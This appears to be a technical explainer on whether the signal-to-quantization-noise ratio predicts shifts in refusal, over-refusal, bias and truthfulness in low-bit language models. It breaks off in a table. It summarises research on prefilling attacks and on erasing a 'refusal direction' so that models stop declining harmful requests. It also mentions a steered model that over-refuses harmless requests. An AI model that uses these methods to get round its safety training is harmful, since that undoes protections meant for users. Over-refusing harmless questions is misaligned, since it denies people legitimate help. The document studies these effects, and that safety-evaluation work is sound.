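# Does average quantization noise (SQNR) predict which safety behaviours change when language models are served at fewer bits?

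## Low-bit serving and the safety behaviours at stake

Quantization rounds a language model's numbers to a coarse grid, so that they can be stored or computed with using only a few bits each. Developers usually train and evaluate a model at 16 bits. Many people then run a copy at 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer because it is smaller and faster, and nearly every number in that copy has a small rounding error. Engineers summarise these errors with the signal-to-quantization-noise ratio (SQNR), the average power of the original numbers divided by the average power of the errors, usually given in decibels. By a standard rule, each bit removed lowers the SQNR by about 6.02 decibels. But safety training matters in particular decisions, such as whether to decline a request for help with a burglary, and an average over billions of numbers may not predict those.

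### Why fewer bits, and which numbers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for every token the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), this reading, rather than the arithmetic, usually limits speed, so smaller weights make generation faster. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, includes a tool called *quantize*, whose documentation gives figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. At 16 bits, the model takes 14.96 GiB and generates 29 tokens a second, while a common 4-bit copy takes 4.58 GiB and generates 72. Reading the prompt, which is limited by arithmetic, gets slightly slower, falling from 923 tokens a second at 16 bits to 822 at 4 bits.

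Engineers can round activations and the key-value (KV) cache as well as weights. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes for each token. Rounding them along with the weights lets the chip multiply in low-precision arithmetic, which speeds up prompt reading and large batches. The KV cache holds values that the attention mechanism has computed for earlier tokens and will need again. It grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues report in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that the cache often dominates graphics memory once contexts reach 128,000 tokens. W4A16 is shorthand for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W4A4 means 4 bits for both, and W4A4KV4 adds a 4-bit cache.

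A 4-bit weight takes up slightly more than 4 bits because each group of weights shares a scale, which the file also has to store. The default format tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) stores a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, the total is 5 bits. The largest weight in a group normally sets the scale, so a single outlier forces the other weights in its group onto a coarser grid.

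Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ are methods for choosing the rounded values. Round-to-nearest moves each number to the closest grid point. GPTQ rounds a layer so that its output on sample text stays close to the original, and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors. AWQ uses activations to find the weights that matter most and, according to the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, rescales the weights to protect them. All three can produce the same 4-bit format, so you can't tell from the bits per weight which method was used.

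Other names refer to the grid or the file format. GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and Q4_K_M is a preset within it that mixes several quantization types across the model, averaging 4.89 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point number, usually with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use a 4-bit floating-point number whose possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values a power-of-two scale, while NVFP4 gives each block of 16 a finer 8-bit scale and adds another scale for the whole tensor (the array of numbers). The bitsandbytes library provides NF4, a 4-bit weight grid with levels spaced to suit a bell curve, and LLM.int8(), which rounds weights and activations to 8 bits but keeps outlier channels at 16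 bits. A *build* is one quantized copy of a model, made with one method, format and set of options.

### Five behaviours and their judges

The simplest safety behaviour is refusing a direct harmful request. Researchers send the model a fixed list of requests, often the 520 instructions in AdvBench, and report the share it declines, called the refusal rate. It is harder to refuse a jailbreak, in which the user disguises the request with a story or a role. Test sets such as WildJailbreak collect these tactics. Some researchers also use prefilling, where they write the first words of a compliant reply and check whether the model continues it.

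Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines a harmless request. XSTest measures it with 250 safe prompts, and WildJailbreak adds 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to training, where the model learns to refuse in response to cues in the harmful examples, even though some of those cues are harmless. Refusal and over-refusal have to be interpreted together, because a build that refuses more of everything looks safer on AdvBench but is only less useful.

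Social bias and truthfulness are usually tested with multiple-choice questions. BBQ asks about people from different social groups, and its ambiguous items leave out the facts needed to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA offers a true answer alongside false ones that people commonly believe. The scoring method can affect results on these tests more than the choice of model does. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" on 0.6% of ambiguous BBQ items when they scored each option separately, and on 47.8% when they listed the options with letters. Bias can also appear in free text, and *QuantiBias* (2026) tests open-ended replies as well as multiple choice.

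Scoring free-text replies requires a judge. The simplest is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry"; the alternatives are a classifier trained for the job, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, or a general model with a rubric. Abbas and colleagues checked several judges against human labels on 90 AdvBench replies, deliberately including many awkward cases. A common keyword list caught 33.3% of the refusals. It missed refusals from a model family that uses a curly apostrophe and refusals that came after a long preamble. Fixing both faults raised the figure to 80%, and WildGuard reached 95.2% on the 86 replies it judged. The two human annotators also often disagreed. Before they settled their differences, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kaya used a general model as judge, and it marked 21.1% of one model's prefilled replies as harmful, while Kaya,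 labelling them blind, marked 38.3%. Much of that gap came from replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply.

A judge that errs equally on both versions of a model does limited damage to the comparison between them. Suppose a detector catches 80% of refusals and raises no false alarms. If the true refusal rate falls from 70% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 56% to 48%, so the change is understated but in the right direction. If instead the true rate stays at 60%, but quantization changes the model's phrasing so that the detector catches only 70% of refusals, the measured rate falls from 48% to 42%, and the whole six-point drop is an artefact. Abbas and colleagues measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits with their repaired keyword detector, and estimate that 1.1 points of it were detector error.

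### Why refusal might be fragile

Standard safety training acts mostly on the opening of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base model, which has had no safety training and gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmful share fell to 2.1%. Conversely, as they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completion rose from near zero to over 50%. They attribute this to training examples, which almost never show a reply that starts to comply and then stops. The shallowness comes from the usual training method and can be reduced. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports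 that a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

If the opening settles the matter, a rounding error that swaps one early token can change everything after it.

Refusal also depends on a small part of the model's internal state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each layer and token position, they subtracted a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, then kept the difference that worked best in validation as the direction **r**. To erase this direction, they replaced every activation **x** with **x** − (**r̂** · **x**)**r̂**, where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length one. The models then largely stopped refusing harmful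 requests. Adding **r** instead made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks too strong. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but pushing activations along any of them raised refusal and over-refusal in nearly the same way. *Minionese* (2026) reviews the same literature and cites studies that find whole cones of directions able to control refusal, and others that separate a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. The evidence still indicates that refusal depends on a few dimensions out of thousands. None of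 these experiments involved quantization, and erasing a direction is far more drastic than adding rounding noise to it, so they make a failure concentrated in those dimensions plausible but don't show that one occurs.

### Margin, flip, churn and shift

Suppose a model is choosing the first word of its reply, and scores the first word of a refusal at 14.2 and "Sure" at 13.9. The gap of 0.3 is the *decision margin*. A rounding error that moves the gap by 0.5 towards "Sure" reverses the choice, but the same error would not change the choice on a prompt with a margin of 6. A *flip* is a single decision that differs between the original model and the build.

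For example, the original model might refuse 70 of 100 harmful prompts and answer the other 30. If 8 of the refusals become answers in the quantized build and 8 of the answers become refusals, the build also refuses 70. Its *churn*, the share of decisions that flip in either direction, is 16%, and its *shift*, the net change in the refusal rate, is zero. If instead 12 refusals became answers and 4 answers became refusals, churn would still be 16%, but the shift would be −8 percentage points.

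Real quantized models can change many individual decisions while their overall results barely move. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of models that score or compare answers, reports that rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions but moved accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, because 94 decisions flipped in one direction between right and wrong and 96 flipped in the other. Kaya found that even 8-bit builds changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prefilled prompts, with no significant change in the overall rate.

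Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term "flips" to this field in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, suggest that gains and losses cancel out on exam questions because models' wrong answers have thinner margins than their right ones. On the MMLU exam benchmark, a 4-bit Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the answers the original model had right and 13.2% of those it had wrong. The original had more right answers than wrong ones, so gains and losses were about even. Changes in refusals need not cancel out this way. If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts, only two responses can flip to refusals while 98 can flip the other way, so noise with no preferred direction can still lower the refusal rate.

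### Three meanings of "tail"

People who suspect that SQNR hides safety damage often say the damage is "in the tail", a phrase that can mean quite different things.

An extreme value in a tensor coarsens the quantization grid for its whole group. The *crest factor*, the largest magnitude divided by the root-mean-square value, measures how severe this effect is. The coarser grid adds noise power, which lowers the measured SQNR even though the number of bits stays the same.

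It can also mean directions in the activations that carry little energy. Llama-3-8B's internal state has 4,096 dimensions. If rounding noise were spread evenly over them and then grew tenfold in amplitude along one direction only, total noise power would rise by 2.4%, or about 0.1 decibels. An engineer would not notice so small a rise, but behaviour might change considerably if that direction were the one for refusal. Researchers would have to measure whether refusal directions are low in energy and whether quantizers put extra noise there.

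The tail can also mean the prompts on which the model is close to deciding the other way. This tail depends on the test set as much as on the model, and SQNR contains no information about it. Evenly spread noise with no outliers would still flip these prompts first.

SQNR gives one figure per build or per tensor, but there are five behaviours to predict. Alone, it could at best predict how much a build disturbs decisions in general. Predicting which behaviour changes would require more information, such as the margins. No published study appears to have compared measured SQNR with changes in refusal across many builds. Most experiments measure a related quantity instead, such as bits per weight, the size of the weight error, or perplexity (how badly a model predicts reference text). The question is therefore whether, among builds of one model, a lower SQNR goes with a larger shift in refusal,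 over-refusal, bias or truthfulness, or whether builds with the same average noise can shift different behaviours, and in opposite directions.

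## The SQNR rule: derivation, assumptions and predictions

Deriving the 6.02 dB rule takes a few lines of algebra. The derivation depends on assumptions about the numbers being rounded and the grid they are rounded to, and language models meet some of these assumptions better than others. It also covers only the rounding error, so predicting refusals from SQNR requires further assumptions.

### From step size to decibels

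Take a group of weights that share one scale. Let M be the largest magnitude in the group and σ the root-mean-square value, which measures the typical size. The usual symmetric quantizer with b bits has 2^(b−1) − 1 levels on each side of zero, so a 4-bit grid runs from −7 to 7. The top level has to land on M, which fixes the step between neighbouring levels:

Δ = M / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Suppose the weights are 0.12, −0.33, 0.48 and 0.70. At 4 bits the step is 0.1, and they round to 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the group also contains a weight of 5.6, the step grows to 0.8, and the same four weights round to 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8.

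Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most half a step, Δ/2. If the grid is fine, a value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels, so the error e is roughly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. The noise power is the average of e² over that interval. The integral of e² is Δ³/12, and dividing by the interval's width, Δ, gives Δ²/12.

The signal power is σ². Dividing it by the noise power and substituting for Δ gives

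SQNR = 12 (2^(b−1) − 1)² / CF²

where CF is the crest factor, M/σ. To convert this to decibels, take ten times the base-10 logarithm. With more than a few bits, 2^(b−1) − 1 is close to 2^(b−1), and the result simplifies to

SQNR in dB ≈ 6.02b + 4.77 − 20 log₁₀ CF

Removing a bit doubles the step Δ, which quadruples the noise power Δ²/12 and lowers SQNR by 10 log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6.02 dB. At 20 dB the noise has 1% of the signal's power, so a typical error is a tenth of a typical value.

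Textbooks often give other constants because they assume a particular signal. Values spread evenly over the grid's whole range have a crest factor of √3, or 4.77 dB, which cancels the constant and leaves 6.02b. A sine wave that fills the range has a crest factor of √2, or 3.01 dB, which leaves 6.02b + 1.76. This is why people quote both 96 dB and 98 dB for 16-bit audio.

### What bits and outliers cost

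The lowest possible crest factor is 1, which occurs when every value in a group has the same magnitude. The exact formula then gives an SQNR of 52.9 dB at 8 bits and 27.7 dB at 4. These are limits of the formula and not realistic measurements, since values that all equalled M or −M would sit exactly on the grid and have no error. An outlier that raises the crest factor to 8 lowers the SQNR by 18 dB at any bit width. That leaves about 35 dB at 8 bits, where a typical error is under 2% of a typical value, and about 10 dB at 4 bits, where it is a third.

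| Bits | SQNR, crest factor 1 | SQNR, crest factor 2.5 | SQNR, crest factor 8 | Cost of removing one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.9 dB | 44.9 dB | 34.8 dB | 6.1 dB |
| 6 | 40.6 dB | 32.7 dB | 22.6 dB | 6.3 dB |
| 5 | 34.3 dB | 26.4 dB | 16.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| 4 | 27.7 dB | 19.7 dB | 9.6 dB | 7.4 dB |
| 3 | 20.3 dB | 12.4 dB | 2.3 dB | 9.5 dB |

Removing a bit lowers SQNR by close to 6.02 dB only when there are many bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 on this grid lowers it by 7.4 dB, because the number of levels on each side of zero falls by more than half, from 7 to 3. An asymmetric grid, which uses all 2^b levels, goes from 15 steps to 7 and loses 6.6 dB.

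Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, measured crest factors in 10,752 weight, activation and gradient tensors from Llama-3.1-8B. With one scale per channel, the median was 6.2, a quarter of the tensors had crest factors of about 12 or higher, and the maximum was 60. With one scale for every 32 values, the median fell to 2.48 and the maximum to 4.26. Small groups help because the crest factor of G values can't exceed √G, which it reaches when only one value is nonzero.

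Engineers can also lower the crest factor by rotating the numbers before rounding them. A Hadamard rotation mixes the values in a group, which spreads an outlier's energy over all of them. Applying the inverse rotation to whatever the group multiplies keeps the layer's output the same apart from rounding. In Jokar's example of 16 values, 15 from a bell curve and one outlier, rotation cut the crest factor from 3.7 to 1.9 and raised the measured SQNR at 4 bits from 17.2 to 21.6 dB. The formula gives 16.3 and 22.1 dB, each within a decibel of the measured value.

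Two builds with the same number of bits can differ by several decibels in SQNR, depending on their group size and whether the engineers rotated the numbers. A study that reports only bits per weight has not measured SQNR, even approximately, unless it kept group size and rotation fixed.

### When the noise model holds

W. F. Sheppard used Δ²/12 in 1898 to correct statistics computed from binned data. W. R. Bennett developed the noise model in *Spectra of Quantized Signals* (1948), when faster electronic devices had begun to let engineers quantize speech, music and television. In a 1956 MIT thesis, Bernard Widrow worked out the conditions under which the model is exact.

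*Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) explains these conditions by comparing rounding with sampling. A digital recorder can recover a sound wave exactly if it takes samples often enough for the wave's highest frequency. Similarly, if the probability distribution of the values is smooth enough for the step size, the rounding error is exactly uniform, averages zero, has power Δ²/12 and is uncorrelated with the values. For bell-curve data, this holds very closely even when the step is as large as the standard deviation σ. Other distributions usually need much smaller steps.

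The formula for Δ makes the ratio of the step to σ equal to the crest factor divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. For a 4-bit group of 32 values with the median crest factor that Chen and colleagues found, this ratio is 0.35, which is small enough for the rule to hold. With one scale per channel, it is 0.89 at the median crest factor and 1.7 at the upper quartile, and tensors with such high crest factors do not follow a bell curve anyway. For the worst tensor, with a crest factor of 60, the formula gives −8 dB at 4 bits, which would mean more noise than signal. That is impossible because zero is one of the levels, so rounding to the nearest level never produces an error larger than the value itself. The rule is therefore reliable for 8-bit grids and for 4-bit grids with small groups, but not for 4-bit grids with coarse scales and large outliers.

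The derivation also assumes that no value exceeds the top of the grid. Setting the scale by the largest value guarantees this. Some quantizers instead clip the largest values to allow a smaller step for the rest, which adds clipping error to the rounding error. Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications*, found that for bell-curve data at 8 bits, SQNR was highest with clipping at four standard deviations. Clipping may be riskier in language models. Jokar cites an experiment in which zeroing the outlier dimensions of the activations did far more damage than removing the same number of random dimensions, so the few values that a quantizer clips may be important to the model's output.

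"Uncorrelated" is also weaker than "independent". As Widrow and colleagues point out, a value completely determines its own quantization error. Weights are rounded once, so the same errors are present for every prompt. If those errors lower the score of "I cannot" relative to "Sure" on some type of request, they will do so every time a user makes that request. Treating them as noise is reasonable for an average over millions of weights, but that average may not describe the error along any one direction in the activations. GPTQ doesn't fit the noise model because it is designed to make errors partly cancel in the layer's output. Its SQNR has to be measured from that output rather than calculated with the formula.

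### From one group to a whole layer

A layer multiplies a matrix of weights **W** by a vector of activations **x**, and both may carry rounding errors. Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, define the layer's SQNR as the average power of the correct output **Wx** divided by the average power of the error in it. For integer grids with negligible clipping, they derive

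SQNR ≈ 12 × [N(bₓ)² C(**x**) ∥ N(b_w)² C(**W**)] × A(**x**, **W**)

N(b) is the number of steps in the grid, 2^b − 1, for activations with bₓ bits and weights with b_w bits. C is what they call *concentration*: the average squared length of the vectors divided by the average squared range that the grid has to cover. It plays the part of the crest factor, but it rises when there are fewer outliers. (Older work on signal coding uses the word in the opposite sense, for energy packed into a few coordinates.)

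The symbol ∥ combines the two sources of error. Noise powers add, so a ∥ b is 1/(1/a + 1/b), and the worse source dominates. For example, if rounding only the weights gives 30 dB and rounding only the activations gives 20 dB, rounding both gives 19.6 dB. Four more bits for the weights add about 24 dB to the weights' SQNR but raise the total only to 20.0 dB, while four more bits for the activations raise it to 29.8 dB. In Llama-3-8B, Federici and colleagues found that the activations were the worse source. W4A16 and W4A4 builds of the same model can therefore have very different SQNRs, although people call both 4-bit.

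The last factor, A, is *alignment*, the average power of the output divided by the product of the summed squared weights and the average squared length of **x**. Rounding noise is spread roughly equally across all directions, so SQNR is higher when the activations vary mostly along directions that the weights amplify than when they vary along directions that contribute little to the output. Rotations can't change the alignment. In the matrix that closes each feed-forward block (the down-projection), Federici and colleagues estimate that a better transform could improve it by about 10 dB, as much as adding nearly two bits to both weights and activations. Their own transform improves concentration and alignment together. With it, almost every layer of Qwen3-8B had a higher SQNR at W4A4 than at W6A6 without it.

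In tests on the linear layers of Llama-3.2-1B and a rotated Qwen3-8B, at W4A4, W4A8 and W8A8, the approximation came close to the measured SQNR for nearly all layers between 5 and 50 dB. The exception was the down-projection in layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B, where the measured SQNR was higher than the formula predicted. The start-of-text token produces a very large activation in that layer and dominates the average.

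Suppose, for example, that 999 ordinary tokens each have an output power of 1 and an error power of 0.1, which is an SQNR of 10 dB. The opening marker has an output power of 100,000 and an error power of 10, which is 40 dB. The total power is about 101,000 for the signal and 110 for the noise, so the layer's SQNR is 29.6 dB. That looks good on its own, but every token of the user's request has an SQNR of only 10 dB. Averaging power gives the most weight to the tokens with the most power, and these need not be the ones that determine whether the model refuses.

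### Why floating-point formats are different

FP8 uses eight bits and NVFP4 uses four, so by the rule of 6.02 dB per bit, their SQNRs should differ by about 24 dB. The actual difference is about half that.

A floating-point number divides its bits between an exponent, which gives the rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the position between one power of two and the next. The step between representable values doubles at each power of two, so the rounding error is roughly proportional to the value. Extra exponent bits extend the range the format can represent, but only extra mantissa bits make the steps finer. The common FP8 format has three mantissa bits and the 4-bit numbers in NVFP4 have one, so at 6.02 dB per mantissa bit their SQNR differs by 12.04 dB.

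Whalen, Ito and Sakamoto (2026), in *KBBQ*, tested this prediction on matrix multiplications from six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They rounded both inputs of each multiplication to FP8 and then to 4-bit floating point, and compared the output errors. The median difference was 13.24 dB. They suggest that the extra 1.2 dB comes from the scales, since their FP8 version had one scale per tensor and their 4-bit version had one for every 16 values.

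Chen and colleagues derive an SQNR ceiling for floating-point formats of 13.80 dB plus 6.02 dB per mantissa bit, or 31.9 dB for FP8. They also built integer counterparts of the standard formats, with the same block sizes and scales, and measured all of them on the Llama-3.1-8B tensors.

| Format | Total bits | Mantissa bits | Values per scale | Average SQNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXINT8 | 8 | none (integer) | 32 | 40.35 dB |
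| MXFP8 | 8 | 3 | 32 | 31.50 dB |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 20.60 dB |
| NVINT4 | 4 | none (integer) | 16 | 20.55 dB |

The MXFP8 figure agrees with the theory that Widrow and colleagues set out 29 years earlier. They put floating-point noise at 0.180 × 2^(−2p) of the signal power, where p counts the mantissa bits and the implied leading 1. With p = 4, that gives an SQNR of 31.5 dB. The total number of bits is a misleading guide to SQNR across these formats, because two 8-bit formats are nearly 9 dB apart, and a 6-bit floating-point format with three mantissa bits has the same SQNR as MXFP8 when crest factors are small.

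Outliers also affect floating-point formats differently, because small values keep their finer steps even beside an outlier. The steps stop shrinking only below the smallest exponent. The largest value in MXFP8 is about 229,000 times the smallest, so this limit hardly ever matters, and the measured SQNR stays almost constant whatever the crest factor. In the 4-bit format the ratio is only 12, and large outliers do reduce the SQNR. Rotation, which helps integer formats, raised the SQNR of NVINT4 from 20.55 to 21.65 dB but slightly lowered that of NVFP4, from 20.60 to 20.35 dB.

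### Three predictions about behaviour

This algebra doesn't cover behaviour, so using SQNR as a guide to safety requires assuming that noisier internal values lead to more changed decisions. Three predictions follow from that assumption, each harder to satisfy than the last.

The mildest prediction is that fewer bits change behaviour more, provided that the model, the method and the type of format stay the same. A rough argument gives the size of the effect. If rounding adds a random error with standard deviation s to each prompt's decision margin, only prompts with margins of about s or less are at much risk of changing. While s is small compared with the spread of margins, the number of these prompts is proportional to s, and so churn is too. Since s doubles with each bit removed, churn should roughly double as well.

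From 8 bits to 4 on the symmetric grid, the step grows by a factor of 127/7, or about 18. Churn can't rise by that factor everywhere, because Kaya's 8-bit builds already changed up to 10% of the judged labels on prefilled prompts, and eighteen times that is more than 100%. For whole replies, in which one swapped word can change everything after it, churn must stop doubling with each bit removed well before 4 bits. The weaker claim, that churn rises as bits fall, could still be true. For benchmark scores, *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the signal-to-noise ratio and performance almost always fall together as bits are removed. But the argument doesn't predict the direction of any shift in refusals.

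A stronger claim is that builds of one model with equal SQNR behave alike, whatever method or format produced them. If that were true, an engineer could measure SQNR and skip the safety tests. A result from Chen and colleagues counts against this claim. NVINT4 and NVFP4 had almost the same average SQNR, but when Chen and colleagues quantized 12 models in each format, NVINT4 did worse on all 12. They measured KL divergence, which compares a build's next-token probabilities with the original model's, on ordinary encyclopedia text. They attribute the difference to tensors with high crest factors, where integer formats do especially badly. With rotation, NVINT4 did better on all 12.

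This is suggestive but not a clean test, because the average SQNR came from one model and a third of the tensors in it were gradients, which serving doesn't use. Two formats could match on that average and still differ on the weights and activations of the other 11 models. A proper test would match the formats on the SQNR of the layer outputs in each model and then compare decisions. Even then, the decisions could differ, because extra noise in a single direction out of thousands hardly changes the average.

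The rule's strongest prediction is that a safe SQNR level for one model is also safe for others. Engineers have long used such thresholds. Gonugondla and colleagues report that in earlier work on image classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet-18, layers needed 10 to 40 dB to keep accuracy within 1% of the original. *A Layer Importance Metric for Quantization Accounting for the Speed-Quality Trade-off* (2026) calls SQNR a "universal degradation indicator" for language models, treating a layer at 40 to 50 dB as undistorted and one below 20 dB as having lost significant information.

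The older range is hard to reconcile with a universal threshold, since 10 and 40 dB differ by a factor of 1,000 in noise power, or about five bits. The newer one is hard to reconcile with FP8 results. FP8 tensors stay near 31.5 dB, well short of "undistorted", but when Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model in MXFP8, it averaged 56.86% on six common-sense tests, against 56.89% for the same model trained at 16 bits. That model could adapt to the noise during training, however, which a model quantized afterwards can't. For refusals, churn also depends on how many prompts lie near the boundary between refusing and complying. A model far from that boundary may keep refusing at 15 dB on requests where a model close to it already changes its answers at 25 dB.

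### One number cannot rank five behaviours

A single SQNR for the whole build gives no basis for predicting that one behaviour will change more than another. Anyone who predicts that refusal will change first is also assuming something else, such as that refusals have thin margins or depend on a few fragile directions. That assumption may well be right, but it requires separate evidence.

One could instead compute a separate ratio on the prompts for each behaviour. Zhou and colleagues show that the ratio for the same build can differ between sets of prompts. For weight-only quantization, they express a layer's signal-to-noise ratio in decibels as the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, plus a term for how strongly the activations drive the original weights, minus a term for how strongly they drive the errors. The first term is fixed once the model is quantized, but the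 other two depend on the prompts. In 3-bit models, they found a lower ratio on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on encyclopedia text or common-sense questions, mainly because the activations from the mathematics problems lined up more closely with the rounding errors.

Researchers could do the same with harmful requests, jailbreaks and bias questions. They would have to average carefully, since Zhou and colleagues warn that a few high-energy channels can dominate a ratio pooled over the whole model, and they prefer the median channel. They would also still need the margins. If rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the gap between refusing and complying, it will reverse about 16% of decisions with a margin of 0.5 and practically none with a margin of 6. Suppose blunt requests for bomb-making instructions mostly have margins near 6, and harmless questions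 that sound dangerous mostly have margins near 0.5. Rounding will then change over-refusal but not refusal of harmful requests, even if the SQNR is the same on both sets of prompts.

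## Signal-to-noise ratio and benchmark performance in 76 quantized configurations

The strongest evidence that SQNR predicts behaviour comes from tests of ability, such as exam questions and school mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues measured SQNR inside 76 quantized builds and found that builds with a higher ratio usually kept more of the original model's benchmark performance. For models of different sizes, however, the result depended on how they averaged the ratio.

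### Builds, benchmarks and pairs

Zhou and colleagues quantized only the weights of ten models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They applied GPTQ to all ten at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, which gave 40 configurations. They also applied round-to-nearest, AWQ and SpQR to six of the models at 4 and 3 bits, which gave another 36. SpQR keeps a small fraction of outlier weights at higher precision.

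Five of the 11 benchmarks cover commonsense (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and SocialIQA), two cover knowledge (TriviaQA and MMLU) and four cover reasoning (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA, MathQA and GSM8K). None measures refusal, over-refusal, social bias or truthfulness.

The score is *retention*, the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that a build keeps. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. If the original model gets 65% and the build gets 55%, retention is (55 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 75%.

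To measure the ratio, they ran the original model and the quantized build on the same text and compared their hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. For each channel (one coordinate of the vector), they divided the sum of the squared original values by the sum of the squared differences. All of the noise comes from quantization, so this is a measured SQNR, not an estimate from the number of bits. It includes errors carried over from earlier layers.

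They then compared pairs of builds that differed in only one factor (the number of bits, the method or the model size), leaving out pairs whose retention differed by less than one percentage point. A pair counts as agreeing if the build with the higher ratio also has the higher retention, which would happen half the time by chance.

| What differs within the pair | How the ratio is summarised | Agreement |
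|---|---|---|
| Bits (177 pairs) | any of the summaries | 98.3% |
| Method (189 pairs) | any of the summaries | 86.8–89.4% |
| Model size | typical channels | 87.7–89.2% |
| Model size | cleanest channels (99th percentile) | 67.7% |
| Model size | total energy | 47.7% |

SQNR and benchmark performance disagreed on only three of the 177 pairs (98.3% agreement), but guessing that more bits are better would also have been right nearly every time. The result confirms that noise rises and performance falls as bits are reduced, but it doesn't show that measuring SQNR adds anything to counting bits.

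The comparison of methods is a better test, because both builds in a pair have the same number of bits. Agreement of 87% to 89% means that the ratio gives the wrong order in about one of every eight or nine comparisons. Some of these comparisons were also easy, because at 3 bits round-to-nearest had the lowest overall retention and SpQR the highest on all six models, which determines the order in five of the six pairings of methods for each model. Still, the ratio captures some differences between methods that the number of bits can't.

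### Why total energy fails across model sizes

The summary closest to the definition of SQNR does no better than chance. It divides the total signal energy over all layers, tokens and channels by the total noise energy. A few high-energy channels can dominate this ratio, so the typical-channel summaries take the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the channel ratios in each layer, and then the median over layers.

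Suppose the ordinary channels of a small model have a total signal of 100 and a total noise of 10 (10 dB), and its one giant channel has a signal of 10,000 and a noise of 10 (30 dB). In a larger model, the ordinary channels have a signal of 100 and a noise of 3 (about 15 dB), and the giant channel has a signal of 1,000 and a noise of 1 (30 dB). The ratio of total signal to total noise is 27.0 dB for the small model and 24.4 dB for the larger one. The larger model has a lower total ratio because its giant channel carries less signal, even though its ordinary channels have a higher ratio and its giant channel has the same ratio.

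This can't happen when two builds differ only in bits or method. Both come from the same original model, so their signal energy is identical and the total-energy ratio ranks them by noise alone. Average power is therefore a reasonable way to compare builds of one model on ability, but a poor basis for an SQNR threshold that applies to every model.

### One layer, two tasks

The three-part split of the ratio described earlier shows where the error starts. Zhou and colleagues computed it for each output channel of a quantized module, using the original model's activations so that no earlier errors were present. In decibels:

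ratio = M + S − N

M is the squared length of the channel's weights divided by the squared length of their rounding errors. S is the average squared output divided by the product of the squared length of the weights and the average squared length of the activations. N is S computed with the rounding errors in place of the weights. S is essentially the alignment term that Federici and colleagues use, but they assume the errors point in no particular direction, whereas N measures where the actual errors point.

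For example, a channel might have weights (1, 1) and rounding errors (0.1, −0.1). The squared lengths are 2 and 0.02, so M is 20 dB. If one task produces the activations (2, 1), the correct output is 3, the error is 0.1 and the ratio is 29.5 dB. If another task produces (2, −1), the correct output is 1, the error is 0.3 and the ratio is 10.5 dB. The weights, rounding and activation length are the same in both cases, but the ratio differs by 19 dB, equivalent to about three bits of precision.

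In the real models, removing bits mostly lowered M, while the choice of method affected both M and N. SpQR had a higher M and a lower N than the other methods, and round-to-nearest had a low M and a high N. AWQ had small weight errors, but the activations aligned more closely with them, which cancelled part of the benefit. The low ratio on GSM8K came mainly from a high N.

Benchmark scores also differ by type of task. The table gives retention at 3 bits.

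| 3-bit build | Commonsense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
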